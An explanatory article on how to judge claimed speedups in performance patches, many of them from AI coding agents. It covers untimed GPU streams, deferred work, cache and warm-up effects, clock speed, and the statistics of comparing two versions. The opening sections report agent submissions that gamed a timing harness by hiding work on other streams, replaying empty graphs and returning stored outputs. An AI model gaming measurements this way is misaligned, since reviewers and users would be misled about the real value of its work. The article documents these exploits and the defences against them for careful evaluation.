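A better timer would not show whether both versions do the same work when a submission lowers precision or replays outputs. Deliberate interference with the timer calls for a measurement harness that the submitted code cannot change. The 100 submissions with work on other streams, 17% of the rejections, are the clearest cases of a timer that misses some of the work.

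These shares don't carry over to pull requests. The agents repeatedly tried to lower a measured time, so they had more chances to find a flaw in the harness than an agent that writes one patch and times it once. The table also counts only what the checks caught, so it omits any faults they missed and may include false alarms. Still, it shows that untimed work turns up often enough to justify a routine check.

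To catch work that the timer misses, Lin and colleagues added extra synchronization and banned submissions from using additional streams. They acknowledge that the ban may keep honest code from matching a baseline that benefits from several streams, but they expect the loss to be small for compute-heavy GPU kernels. A project that reviews ordinary patches doesn't need such a ban if it synchronizes the whole device before stopping the timer.

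Graph replay has a related weakness. In one submission, the GPU kernel did not run on the stream the program was recording, so the graph contained no work. The replays finished almost at once and left the correct output from the first pass in place. Lin and colleagues treat the case as an exploit, but an author who combines two libraries could make the same mistake by accident. Clearing the output before a timed replay and checking it afterwards would reveal the problem.

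### Postponed work on the CPU

Ordinary CPU code can also return before its work is done. With lazy evaluation, a function returns an object that produces the results only when the caller reads them. Suppose base reads a file and returns a list of a million records in 800 milliseconds, while head returns a lazy sequence in 5 microseconds. If the caller reads all the records, it still waits about 800 milliseconds. If it needs only the first ten, nearly all of the saving is real. The benchmark should therefore read as much of the result as the real caller does.

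A patch may also fail to postpone the work it was meant to postpone. One of the rejected patches that Qi and colleagues re-ran should have made the taiga-ui interface library render only the expanded nodes of a tree. The patched code still created all 1,110 nodes and took 18% longer to render them.

A timer can also miss the work done by an asynchronous function. In Python, calling one creates an object that represents the computation, but the function's body does not run until the program awaits or schedules that object. A timer around the call alone measures only the creation of the object. OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for recording how long parts of a program take, handles asynchronous functions separately so that its timer stops only after the whole function has finished. According to a comment in GeneNetwork's copy of the source code, the timer would otherwise report durations near zero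 for these functions.

A function can hand a task to a background thread and return before the task is finished. To include that work, the benchmark can wait for the thread to finish, or it can record the processor time of the whole process, which includes all its threads. If elapsed time drops from 300 milliseconds to 100 while processor time stays at 300, the patch has moved or spread the work without reducing it. The process's processor time does not include work that the patch has passed to another process or machine.

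Deferred start-up delays work until the program first needs it. For example, Copilot's patch to Thoth, PR 2255, cut load time from about 170 milliseconds to 13, a 13× speedup, but every session would still run the postponed imports at its first INIT command. If those imports account for the whole difference, loading and the imports together still take about 170 milliseconds. The maintainer decided the change wasn't worth making, and the PR closed 2.2 hours after it opened.

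Deferring the work would save time if some sessions never sent an INIT. When a fraction *q* of sessions needs the deferred work, the average session takes 13 + 157*q* milliseconds. If *q* were 0.3, the average would be about 60 milliseconds, a speedup of 2.8×. In Thoth's case *q* is 1, so there is no speedup.

Many Python programs are closer to the favorable case. In the Python developers' discussion of *PEP 690*, a proposal for lazy imports, one participant described command-line tools that load all their modules on every run, although a given command needs only about 30% of them. Deferring the rest removes that work from the run entirely. PyCoder's Weekly's *Lazy imports for Python* cites start-up improvements of up to 70% and memory savings of up to 40% on real command-line tools at Meta. These are the best results, not averages, but they show that deferral can be a substantial optimization.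 Python has since adopted lazy imports. LernerPython's *Python 3.15 lazy imports* (2026) describes a `lazy import` statement, planned for the October 2026 release, that loads a module when the program first uses it.

Maintainers seem less willing to accept patches that defer work. Qi and colleagues found that projects merged 40% of the agents' patches that used lazy or deferred evaluation, compared with 57% of all the performance patches. Some maintainers may have had the same objection as in Thoth, but maintainers gave no reason for most rejections, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

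### When moving work helps the user

Patches that take work off the critical path, the chain of steps a user has to wait for, are the hardest to judge. Such a patch may shorten the user's wait even if the total work stays the same or increases. A benchmark that counts all the work would miss that benefit, while stopping the timer at the first response would leave out the work that was moved elsewhere.

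Suppose a web shop takes 300 milliseconds to confirm an order, 200 of which it spends preparing and emailing a receipt. A patch confirms the order first and handles the receipt in the background. The customer now waits 100 milliseconds instead of 300, and a slightly later receipt is no worse, so the 3× speedup in response time is real.

Whether the shop can also handle more orders depends on what happens during those 200 milliseconds. If the processor spends them building a PDF, four cores can still complete only about 13 orders a second. When orders arrive faster than that, unfinished receipts pile up, and the background work may delay new confirmations. It would then be accurate to describe the patch as speeding up responses, but misleading to say it increases capacity.

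Postponing work gains the user nothing if the next action needs the result. A program that opens in 13 milliseconds and then freezes for 157 at the first click is no faster for someone who clicks at once. It is faster for someone who spends a second reading the screen first, but only if the program does the postponed work during that second. Thoth's patch postponed the work until the INIT command, so an idle second before the command would not have helped.

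It therefore helps to measure the time to the first result the user can act on, the time until all the work is complete, and the total processor time. For example, Copilot opened a PR in the music player Echo that proposed showing cached lyrics first and loading fresh ones in the background. The time to the first result would measure how soon the listener has something to read, and the time to completion would measure how long outdated lyrics might stay on the screen. The project closed the PR after 17 hours without a comment, so there is no record of how its maintainers weighed the faster display against the outdated lyrics.

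A patch that delays work also needs to limit the delay. Qi and colleagues re-ran a patch that made VibeTunnel, a program that shows a terminal in the browser, hold back screen updates until the output paused. On the bursts of output described in the pull request, the patch cut the number of updates by 75%. But when the output was steady, there was no pause, and the terminal's animation stalled for four seconds.

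## Whether the machine is in a representative state: caches, warm-up and clock speed

Even when the timer covers all the work, the same code on the same input can take longer on one run than another. Running time depends partly on which data are already in fast memory, how much of the program the machine has compiled, and how fast the processor's clock is running. A benchmark usually repeats one operation many times in a row on an otherwise idle machine, and few people use software that way.

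### Why repeated runs find their data in the cache

Processors calculate much faster than main memory can deliver data, so they keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. If the data a program needs isn't in a cache, the program has to wait for main memory, and the new data displaces older data in the cache. On a GPU, the most important cache for benchmarks is the L2 cache, which the whole chip shares.

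Suppose a benchmark calls a function 1,000 times on the same small array. The first call fetches the array from main memory, and the other 999 read it from a warm cache. You can therefore learn almost nothing from the average about how fast the function runs with a cold cache, when the data has to come from main memory.

Whether the cache is warm or cold can change the speedup even if the patch saves the same amount of time. Suppose a GPU kernel takes 5 µs with a warm cache and 10 µs with a cold one, and a patch removes 2 µs of calculation. The time falls from 5 µs to 3 with a warm cache, a speedup of 1.67×, but from 10 µs to 8 with a cold one, a speedup of only 1.25×. A warm cache can also hide a benefit. A patch that stores the array in half the space might leave the warm time at 5 µs but halve the extra 5 µs that the cold run spends fetching data, which would cut the cold time from 10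 µs to 7.5, a speedup of 1.33×.

In *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement*, Mao (2025) timed a GPU kernel that copies a 3 MB array. The graphics card had a 6 MB L2 cache, so the input and output just fit. The copy took 9.5 µs with a warm cache and 14.1 µs with a cold one. The difference almost disappears when the data is much larger than the cache. The documentation for NVBench, NVIDIA's benchmarking library, includes results for a 64 MB array on another GPU with 6 MB of L2. Each run took 262.4 µs when it started with a clean cache and 262.0 µs when the runs followed one another directly. The two times are close because the start of the array had left the cache by the end of each run.

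An impossibly fast result can be a sign of a warm cache. Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, a blog post from an AI software project, describes a result that exceeded the hardware's maximum observed speed until the testers cleared the L2 cache. Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends calculating the minimum times the GPU needs to do the arithmetic and to move the data, then using the larger as the lower limit for the benchmark. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of two-byte numbers on an H100 takes at least 0.138 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.029 milliseconds for the data, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is suspect.

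A measured time can be longer than the minimum possible at the card's peak memory speed and still come from a warm cache. Mao's copy moves about 6.3 MB, which takes at least 6.7 µs at peak memory speed, and it took 9.5 µs with a warm cache.

### How benchmarks empty the cache

CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform, has no direct command to empty the L2 cache. Mao's benchmark flushes it by writing to a buffer of the same size before each run, which pushes out the old contents. The clock must start after that write finishes. If a 20 µs flush were included in the timing, the cold times of 10 and 8 µs would become 30 and 28 µs, and the speedup would shrink from 1.25× to 1.07×.

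A benchmark can also rotate through several copies of the input. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for language models, includes a timing function that uses a different copy on each call and calculates the number of copies from the size of the L2 cache. By the time the function returns to the first copy, the others have displaced it from the cache. This takes more memory, but it needs no flush between calls, so it also works with graph replay. Lin and colleagues' harness combines the two approaches by overwriting a 256 MB buffer before each timed run and supplying fresh copies of the inputs at new addresses.

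Neither approach fully measures the time taken to write results to main memory, because the output of a short GPU kernel may still be in the L2 cache when timing stops.

A reviewer can't always tell from a tool's name which state it measured. GPU patches often come with timings from `do_bench`, the benchmarking function in Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. By default, it warms up for 25 milliseconds, times runs for another 100 and returns the mean. Its source code flushes the cache before each timed run, but NVIDIA's *Benchmarking Guidelines* list it as not cache-cold, and its documentation page doesn't mention the flush. Checking the code of the installed version is safest.

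NVBench measures both states. Its "cold" measurement runs the code once per sample with a clean L2 cache, while its "batch" measurement averages many back-to-back runs. The NVBench contributor bernhardmgruber (2025), who proposes showing both when comparing versions, notes that they can differ substantially. For example, some GPU kernels can start before the previous one has finished, and timing such a kernel alone removes that overlap.

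By default, NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute flushes all GPU caches before each pass, so it may report a longer time than a warm benchmark of the same GPU kernel. Mao points out that the flush may be undesirable when the kernel is part of a larger application.

### Whether production is warm or cold

FlashInfer's examples use a cold cache for GPU kernels limited by memory and a warm one for those limited by arithmetic. That is a reasonable default, but the right choice depends on what runs just before the code in production. A benchmark should use a warm cache for a function that repeatedly reads the same small table in an inner loop, and a cold one for a function that runs once per web request, after the server has worked through many megabytes of other data.

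In real use, often only part of the data is warm, meaning already in cache. In a neural network, a layer's input comes from the layer before it and may still be in the L2 cache. The layer's weights, the fixed numbers it multiplies the input by, were last used one full pass earlier, and other layers' weights have probably displaced them since. A fully warm benchmark therefore makes the layer look too fast, and a fully cold one makes it look too slow. It's better to time the whole application, or to run the preceding step untimed before each timed run. If neither is practical, the PR should report both the warm and cold results.

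Ordinary programs that read files have a similar problem, because the operating system keeps recently read files in main memory. Suppose a program takes 4 seconds to read a log file from disk, or 0.2 seconds from memory, and then 1 second to process it. If base runs first, it takes 5 seconds. Head then takes 1.2 seconds, an apparent speedup of 4.2×, even if the patch doesn't affect speed. Reading the file once before either timing removes this bias. But if users open each log only once, they always wait for the disk, so both timings should include the 4-second read.

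### Caches inside the software

A patch can add its own cache. With memoization, a function stores each result and returns the stored copy when it gets the same input again. A benchmark that repeats one input then measures almost only cache hits, which are calls that return a stored result.

The benefit to users depends on the hit rate, the share of calls whose result is already in the cache. Suppose the original function takes 50 milliseconds. In the patched version, a hit takes 0.05 milliseconds and a miss takes 50.1, because on a miss the program also has to check the cache and store the result.

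| Hit rate | Average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 ms | 1,000× |
| 90% | 5.06 ms | 9.9× |
| 50% | 25.1 ms | 2.0× |
| 10% | 45.1 ms | 1.1× |
| 0% | 50.1 ms | just under 1× |

If *h* is the hit rate and a miss takes at least as long as the original computation, the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *h*), however fast the lookup is. At a hit rate of 90%, the limit is 10×. A claim of 1,000× is therefore of little use to a reviewer without an estimate of the hit rate, preferably from a log of real requests. The cache in the wavesurfer.js patch had a hit rate of zero for decoded audio.

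The PR should also report the time of the first call, which is always a miss. If the program keeps its cache in memory, those misses recur after every restart. A user who opens a report once a day may never benefit from a cache that expires after an hour.

Invalidation lowers the hit rate further. When the underlying data changes, the program has to discard the stored result, and the next call is a miss. If users request a result *n* times on average between changes, at least one call in every *n* is a miss, and the speedup can't exceed *n*. Caching a product page that gets four views between price changes can make it at most 4× faster on average. If the program keeps the old result after a change, the page may load faster but show the wrong price.

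Using a new input for every run avoids false cache hits, but it can also hide a real benefit. Lin and colleagues found stored outputs in 67 submissions, which worked because the timing loop repeated the same inputs. The harness now shifts the memory addresses on every run and checks correctness on several random inputs. That suits a contest for the fastest calculation. But random inputs almost never repeat, so a useful cache for a web application would show no gain, even though real visitors request the same pages again. A fairer test for such a patch starts with an empty cache and replays a recorded sequence of real requests in their original order.

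### Warm-up and the steady state

Java, JavaScript and some other languages usually run on a virtual machine, a program that executes other programs. Many virtual machines use just-in-time compilation. They start by running code slowly, find the parts that run often and translate those into fast machine code as the program runs. After that, the program should reach a steady state in which its speed stays roughly constant. Benchmarks therefore begin with untimed warm-up runs.

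Without enough warm-up, the version that runs first can spend time on compilation that speeds up both. Suppose base runs before head in the same process, and both spend most of their time in the same library. Each makes 100 calls. The first 20 calls take 40 milliseconds each, until the library has been compiled, and every later call takes 10. Base then averages 16 milliseconds and head averages 10, so a patch with no effect appears to give a 1.6× speedup.

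The amount of warm-up a benchmark needs is hard to guess. Traini, Cortellessa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards effective assessment of steady state performance in Java software*, ran 586 benchmarks from 30 Java projects. They ran each benchmark in ten fresh processes for at least five minutes per process, far longer than developers normally do. They looked for lasting shifts in the running time, ignoring those below 5%. In 10.9% of the processes, the benchmark never reached a steady state. This happened in at least one process for 43.5% of the benchmarks, but in all ten for none of them.

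The warm-up times the projects' developers chose were too short in 32% of the processes, too long in 48%, and within five seconds of the time needed in 19%. Where warm-up was too short, measurements differed from the steady state by 5% or more in 57% of cases, which is enough to create or hide a modest speedup. The errors were much smaller when Traini and colleagues pooled as many processes as the developers had specified. The median benchmark then showed no significant deviation, although a quarter were still off by more than 6%.

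Benchmarks still usually ran a fixed number of warm-up iterations when *AI-driven Java Performance Testing* (2024) appeared. The alternative is to monitor the measurements during the run and end the warm-up once they become stable. Traini and colleagues found that such methods estimated the warm-up time better than developers did, but still made substantial errors.

Some programs don't settle at their fastest speed however long the warm-up lasts. In *Virtual Machine Warmup Blows Hot and Cold* (2016), Barrett, Bolz-Tereick and colleagues tested six small programs on a range of virtual machines under unusually strict conditions. They rebooted the computer before each process, turned off its network connections and waited for its temperature to return to within 3 °C of the starting value. They ran each program 2,000 times in each of 30 separate processes. Depending on the computer, only 30.0%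 to 43.5% of the program and virtual machine pairs consistently reached a steady state of peak performance. On the two Linux computers, about 17% of the processes ended up slower than they had been earlier.

These results look worse than the Java ones partly because the test was stricter. Barrett and colleagues counted a slowdown as a failure even if the speed then stayed constant, and one bad process in 30 was enough to make a combination inconsistent. Traini and colleagues ran only ten processes per benchmark and accepted any stable speed. Both studies are still evidence against timing a patch in a single process, however many repetitions it contains. Running several fresh processes and plotting the time of each repetition would show whether the speed has settled.

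Discarding the warm-up is also wrong if users never get past it. A command-line tool that runs for 300 milliseconds may still be warming up when it exits, so it should be timed from launch to exit over repeated runs, each in a fresh process. For a server that runs for weeks, discarding the warm-up is reasonable because the first few seconds barely affect the average request.

The effects of warm-up can also wear off when a machine is idle. In *First batch after idle / between workloads is much slower*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that a neural network normally took about 13 milliseconds per batch, but that the first batch after a short gap could take 160. A patch that saved 3 milliseconds per batch would give a speedup of 1.3× under continuous traffic, but only 1.02× for that first batch. This is one user's report, and the user was guessing at the cause, but it is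 a reason to benchmark after a pause if the application gets only occasional requests.

### Clock speed and heat

A processor's clock speed sets how many steps it can take per second, and most processors change their clock speed as they run. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware/Software Environment for Performance Measurements*, a GPU by default lowers its clock speed when idle and raises it when work arrives. It lowers the speed again if average power use reaches a set limit, or if the temperature reaches about 85 °C on most models.

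If base always runs first, it may run on a cool processor and head on a hot one. Suppose a GPU runs at 1,900 MHz when cool and 1,700 MHz when hot, and the kernel's speed is proportional to the clock speed. A patch with a true speedup of 1.10× would then appear to give 0.98×, a slight slowdown. The patch would instead look faster than it is if base ran while the processor was still raising its clock speed after being idle.

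Gaps between runs can also affect clock speed. If a benchmark waits for the GPU after every run, the GPU is briefly idle and uses less power on average, so it can keep a higher clock than it could under continuous load. NVIDIA warns that throughput measured this way can be higher than a fully loaded GPU will reach. An input of all zeros also uses less power than normal data because fewer bits change in memory, so a benchmark with such an input may run at a higher clock.

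Locking the clock at a fixed speed makes results more consistent, unless the GPU still reaches its power or temperature limit. Lin and colleagues lock theirs at 1,500 MHz. NVIDIA makes no general recommendation, because a locked clock usually gives lower average performance than users would get. Locking can also change the speedup. If the lock slows the GPU's arithmetic but not its memory, a patch that removes arithmetic will save a larger share of the time than at normal speed. A locked clock therefore helps detect a small difference, and a final run at normal settings shows how large the difference is for users.

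CPU clock speed also varies with load, heat and power, which affects GPU benchmarks because the CPU launches the work. NVIDIA's *Best practices when benchmarking CUDA applications*, a 2019 talk, reports an average of 2.70 µs for launching an empty GPU kernel, with a relative standard deviation of 16%. Barrett and colleagues turned off turbo boost, which lets a CPU temporarily exceed its normal speed while power and temperature allow. On a laptop or a rented cloud machine, a patch's author may not be able to control any of this. Recording the clock speed and temperature during the run at least shows whether they changed. NVBench discards measurements when it detects that heat has slowed the GPU.

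### What happens between the two timings

Base and head can get the same number of warm-up runs and still start from different states. Arellano, in *Where Did My Microseconds Go?*, describes such a case on the blog of Wafer, a company that benchmarks GPU kernels written by language models. Wafer's test harness timed a reference version, compiled the candidate, then timed the candidate. Compilation took about 30 seconds, during which the operating system moved the harness to a different CPU core. The new core's caches did not hold the data needed to launch GPU work, so the first launches were slow.

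In one example from Arellano's post, the reference took 16.39 µs. The candidate took 23.64 µs with no warm-up after compilation and 18.45 µs after ten warm-up runs. Without warm-up, it looked 44% slower than the reference, when it was really about 13% slower. Arellano calls the candidate 12% faster once warm, but the times in the post contradict this.

The GPU's clock is unlikely to have been responsible, even though the GPU also sat idle during compilation. In Arellano's next test, the harness had to stay on one CPU core during compilation, and the candidate took 18.89 µs with no warm-up, although the GPU had been idle as before. The evidence is limited to a company's account of its own harness, with detailed timings for one GPU kernel. The error did not affect the company's published comparison, which already used 500 warm-up runs. It would matter more to an agent that compiles a patch,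 times it a few times and copies the result into a PR.

Compiling both versions before timing either avoids this problem. Alternating between base and head spreads any gradual change in the machine across both. If the log contains only one block of runs for each version, a reviewer can ask the author to repeat the comparison with head first. If the version that runs second is faster in both orders, the speedup comes from the order rather than the patch.

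## Whether the difference exceeds measurement error

Even on a warmed-up machine, two runs of the same program rarely take exactly the same time, because the operating system may interrupt one of them or move it to another processor core. A measured gain is evidence for a patch only if it is larger than the differences the same procedure produces when the code hasn't changed.

### How many runs a small gain needs

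Consider a task that takes 100 milliseconds on average in base and 96 in head, so that the patch saves 4%. Single runs of either version scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. If the author times each version *n* times and the runs are independent, the measured difference between the two averages is typically off by its standard error:

standard error = √(5²/*n* + 5²/*n*) = 5 × √(2/*n*) milliseconds

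With 3 runs a side, the standard error is about 4.1 milliseconds, slightly more than the gain, and head will look slower than base about one time in six. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of experiments. Here it extends about 11 milliseconds either way, so a measured gain of 4 milliseconds is compatible with a true effect from a 7-millisecond loss to a 15-millisecond gain. With 30 runs a side, the standard error falls to about 1.3 milliseconds, and the interval around the same measured gain runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 milliseconds.

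An 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gain)² runs of each version. If the standard deviation is 5% of the running time, that comes to 25 runs for a 4% gain, 100 for a 2% gain and 400 for a 1% gain. Three runs of each version are enough to make it obvious that a patch halves the running time.

Too few runs also exaggerate the gains that authors report. With 3 runs of each version, the 4-millisecond gain reaches statistical significance only about one time in eight. If the measured scatter is 5 milliseconds, the measured difference has to exceed 11 milliseconds to be significant, which is nearly three times the true gain. An author who posts only significant results from such a benchmark will therefore post figures that are much too high. A large gain from a few noisy runs does not show that the benchmark was sensitive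 enough.

### Mean, median or minimum

Georges, Buytaert and Eeckhout observed in *Statistically Rigorous Java Performance Evaluation* (2007) that some researchers report the average of several runs, while others report the best, second best or worst. According to Qi and colleagues, the 2007 paper showed that reporting the best or the mean of a few runs can reverse a comparison.

Using the minimum is reasonable because interruptions from other programs add time and almost never remove any, so the fastest run should be close to the time the code needs when undisturbed. But the minimum ignores slow runs that the code itself causes. Suppose base always takes 100 milliseconds, while head takes 95 on nine calls out of ten and 145 on the tenth, when it clears a cache. The minimum and the median both show a speedup of 1.05×, but ten calls take 1,000 milliseconds in both versions.

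The minimum also tends to fall as the number of runs rises. If running times are normally distributed with a mean of 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 5, the fastest of 10 runs averages about 92.3 milliseconds and the fastest of 100 about 87.5. An author who compares the fastest of 10 runs of the original code with the fastest of 100 runs of the patched code will on average find a speedup of about 1.05×, even if the patch has no effect on speed.

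The right summary statistic depends on the claim. The mean suits a claim about total computing time, since it counts every slow run in proportion to its length. The median describes a typical run and is less sensitive to a few outliers. Neither describes the slowest 1% of requests, which users of a busy service often complain about. To describe those requests, the author has to report a high percentile, which takes many more runs to estimate.

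### An interval for the speedup

A reviewer wants to know how large the speedup is and how uncertain that figure is. In *Rigorous Benchmarking in Reasonable Time*, Kalibera and Jones (2013) looked at 90 computer systems papers from 2011 that measured execution time and found that 71 gave no measure of variation. Of the 65 papers that reported a ratio of two execution times, only 3 tried to give a confidence interval for it.

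Kalibera and Jones calculate such an interval with a formula that Fieller published in 1954. When each average is known to within a few percent, the formula reduces to something a reviewer can check by hand:

relative error of speedup ≈ √(relative error of base² + relative error of head²)

With 30 runs of each version, the 95% interval around each average in the 100-millisecond example is about ±1.9%. The speedup of 100 ÷ 96, or 1.04×, therefore has an error of about ±2.7%. If the PR reports this as "1.04× (95% interval 1.01 to 1.07)", the reviewer can see that the patch probably helps but that the gain may be as little as 1%.

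The bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula. A script draws 30 timings at random from the 30 base timings, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for head, calculates the speedup, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those speedups is the interval. The method works for medians as well as means and doesn't require normally distributed timings. It can't make up for missing data, though. Three runs allow only ten different resamples, and they probably don't include a slow run that happens once in fifty.

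A rank test checks only whether the two sets of times differ at all. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test sorts all the times together and checks whether one version's runs cluster at the fast end, so an extremely slow run counts no more than one that is barely the slowest. But with 3 runs per version, there are only 20 ways to order the two versions' runs, and in 2 of them every run of one version is faster than every run of the other. If the versions are equally fast, this happens by chance 10% of the time, so a two-sided test at the 5% level can never find a significant difference.

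With a great many runs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Given 100,000 runs of each version, a saving of 0.1 milliseconds on the 100-millisecond task would be more than four standard errors from zero, yet too small to matter. Kalibera and Jones object to significance tests for this reason, and because readers tend to mistake the p-value for the probability that the two versions are equally fast.

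An effect size helps if the reader knows what it measures. For a rank test, it is often based on the probability that a randomly chosen run of head is faster than a randomly chosen run of base. In the 100-millisecond example, that probability is about 71%, compared with 50% for no difference. But on an extremely steady benchmark, a gain of only 1% would bring the probability close to 100%, because it depends on how large the gain is relative to the scatter, not the running time. So the PR still has to give the speedup as well.

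### What has to vary between repetitions

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, but a thousand loops inside one process usually aren't. They share the code that the virtual machine compiled at the start and the program's location in memory. If these differ between processes, the loops will have similar times that the next process will not reproduce.

Kalibera and Jones measured how much timings varied within and between processes on DaCapo, a suite of Java benchmarks. For its text-search program, the repetitions within one process varied by about 3%, but the averages of different processes varied by about 30%. A hundred repetitions in a single process would have left an error of about 30%, while one repetition in each of a hundred processes would have reduced it to about 3%. Other programs in the suite varied more within processes than between them.

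How often to repeat within each process depends on the cost as well as the variation. Kalibera and Jones derive the most efficient number as

repetitions per process = √(cost of a new process ÷ cost of a repetition) × (variation within processes ÷ variation between processes)

rounded up. One benchmark, bloat, took 110 seconds to start and warm up and 35.5 seconds per repetition, with variations of 14% and 2.7%. The formula gives about 9.1, so 10 repetitions per process. For the text-search program it gives 1. The number of processes then sets the precision, and the requirements differ enormously. On one of their machines, 5 processes were enough to measure one benchmark to within 1%, while the text-search program needed 139 to get within 5%.

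Timings can also vary at the next level up, the build. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) varied the link order, the sequence in which the build joins compiled files into one program. This order affects only where a program's code and data sit in memory, not what the program does. The researchers built perlbench with 33 link orders and, for each one, timed the compiler settings -O2 and -O3 five times each. The speedup of -O3 over -O2 ranged from 0.92× to 1.10× depending on the link order, with narrow confidence intervals around each value. In the environment-variable experiment, which comes from the same paper, the speedup for another program, lbm, ranged from 0.88× to 1.09× when only the size of those variables changed.

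These are the extreme cases. The median gap between the best and worst link order was 2 percentage points across twelve programs on one processor, and 8 points across nine of those programs on an older processor. Gaps of this size still matter for a patch with a claimed speedup of 5%, because almost any change to compiled code shifts the code that follows it. A patch that adds a line to a rarely used function might move a busy loop to an address where it happens to run faster. Every run of head would then be faster, but the gain would disappear at the next commit.

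Timing a program in many memory layouts reduces layout bias, which repeated runs in one layout cannot do. Mytkowicz and colleagues timed perlbench in 484 setups, combining 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes, and put the speedup from -O3 at 1.007 ± 0.003. Someone using only one of those setups could have reported an 8% loss or a 10% gain. Curtsinger and Berger's *Stabilizer*, a compiler and runtime system, automates this variation by moving functions and data in memory while the program runs. With the layout randomized, the difference between -O3 and -O2 across a standard suite of programs was indistinguishable from noise. Kalibera and Jones caution that such randomization may introduce far more variation than real systems have.

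Kalibera and Jones also found that layout matters less in longer runs. Mytkowicz and colleagues had used the suite's small "training" inputs to save time. Kalibera and Jones confirmed the effect on those inputs, but on the full-size ones, random layouts made most programs vary by less than 1% and none by more than 1.7%. Two programs became consistently slower with random layouts, one of them by 6.8%. They found little effect on the Java benchmarks. A reviewer can therefore ignore layout when the claimed speedup is 2×, but should ask for several builds when the claimed speedup is 3% and the code is compiled.

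The last level is the machine, which many authors now rent. In *Software Microbenchmarking in the Cloud. How Bad is it Really?* (2019), Laaber, Scheuner and Leitner ran 19 microbenchmarks from four Java and Go projects on nine types of cloud machine, using 50 of each, and on a dedicated server for comparison. The standard deviation ranged from 0.03% of the mean to over 100%. Some benchmarks were steady on every type of machine, but one that took under 5 nanoseconds varied by more than 40% even on the dedicated server, probably because such a short interval is hard to time.

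A third group of benchmarks was steady on some machines and erratic on others. One benchmark's results on Azure fell into two clusters because machines rented under the same name had processors with different clock speeds, according to the hardware records. If an author times the original code on one rented machine and the patched code on another, the ratio may reflect a difference in processors as well as any effect of the patch.

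Laaber and colleagues then looked for the smallest slowdown they could detect 95% of the time with at most 5% false alarms. When the old and new versions ran on different machines, 20 for each version, they could not reliably detect any slowdown in about a fifth of the combinations of benchmark and machine type. When both versions ran on the same machines, they could reliably detect slowdowns in every combination with ten or more machines. With 20 machines, they could detect a slowdown of less than 10% in about 80% of the combinations. The rank test found smaller slowdowns than bootstrap intervals did and took less computation. The data come from cheap two-processor machines in 2017, so the percentages may be out of date, but running both versions on the same machine still removes the differences between machines.

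### A/A controls and interleaving

An A/A control measures a procedure's noise directly by running it on two copies of the same code. Any speedup it shows is error. Laaber and colleagues applied the rank test and the bootstrap intervals to unchanged code and found that both often indicated a change when only one machine was used. A confidence interval from a single machine covers only the variation on that machine, so it can be narrow and still exclude the true difference.

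In every comparison, Sehgal and colleagues timed the unpatched code in a second set of runs as a control. They ran the workload on its own processor cores and confined the operating system's services to the others. They excluded one patch because the two sets of times for its unpatched code differed by more than 5%. For the remaining 82, the ratio of the two sets was between 0.965 and 1.009. Unchanged code could therefore appear to change speed by 3.5% even on a carefully prepared machine, so a reported gain of 3% from a less careful setup deserves little confidence.

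Their threshold of 5% lies just above that range. They also require every head run to beat every base run, which with ten runs a side would happen by chance alone about once in 185,000 comparisons. A similar rule for system calls, instruction counts and other signals, with a 10% threshold, produced no false positives in 1,796 comparisons of base with itself. Such a strict rule also misses some real gains. With the 5-millisecond scatter of the earlier example, a patch that saved 10 milliseconds out of 100 would usually fail, because the slowest head run would take longer than the fastest base run. Some of the 28 patches that Sehgal and colleagues classed as "no clear change" may therefore be real but modest improvements.

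Sehgal and colleagues also ran the versions in turn within each round, which protects against slow drift. Suppose a machine heats up and each run takes 0.1 milliseconds longer than the one before. If 30 runs of base come first and 30 of head follow, the head runs come 30 places later on average, so head looks 3 milliseconds slower even if the code is the same. If the versions alternate, head comes only one place later and the error shrinks to 0.1 milliseconds. Randomizing the order in each round removes the remaining error on average.

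Interleaving also makes small gains easier to detect, as long as the author compares the versions round by round. Part of the scatter usually comes from disturbances that last longer than one run, such as another job on a shared server, and these affect both versions in a round alike. Subtracting one timing from the other cancels them. If shared disturbances have a standard deviation of 4 milliseconds and independent ones 3, the total is 5 (the squares add up, 16 + 9 = 25), but the differences within rounds contain only the independent part. Over 30 rounds, the standard error of the mean difference is then 3 × √(2/30), or about 0.8 milliseconds instead of 1.3.

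An A/A control can't detect timing differences caused by memory layout, because it runs the same executable twice and both copies share one layout. The two sets of base timings can match even when head's link order happens to make it faster. To measure that error, the author has to compare base with a build of base that has a different layout, for instance one linked with the files in another order.

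### A test on 740 known optimizations

The benchmarks used to rate coding agents show what happens when a gain is close to the measurement noise. Each task comes with a reference patch, an optimization that the project's developers made and the benchmark's creators measured as faster. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) retimed the reference patches of three benchmarks. They ran three rounds on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, making twelve replays per patch. The machines had equal numbers of virtual processors and equal memory, but used Intel and AMD chips from different generations.

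Each benchmark has its own rule for what counts as an improvement. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on its performance tests, or 1.1× for some tasks with few tests. SWE-Perf measures each version's runtime 20 times and requires a rank test to support a gain of more than 5%. SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the patched version's times.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
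|---|---|---|---|
| Reference patches | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Faster than base in all twelve replays | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the benchmark's own rule in all twelve | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation across replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

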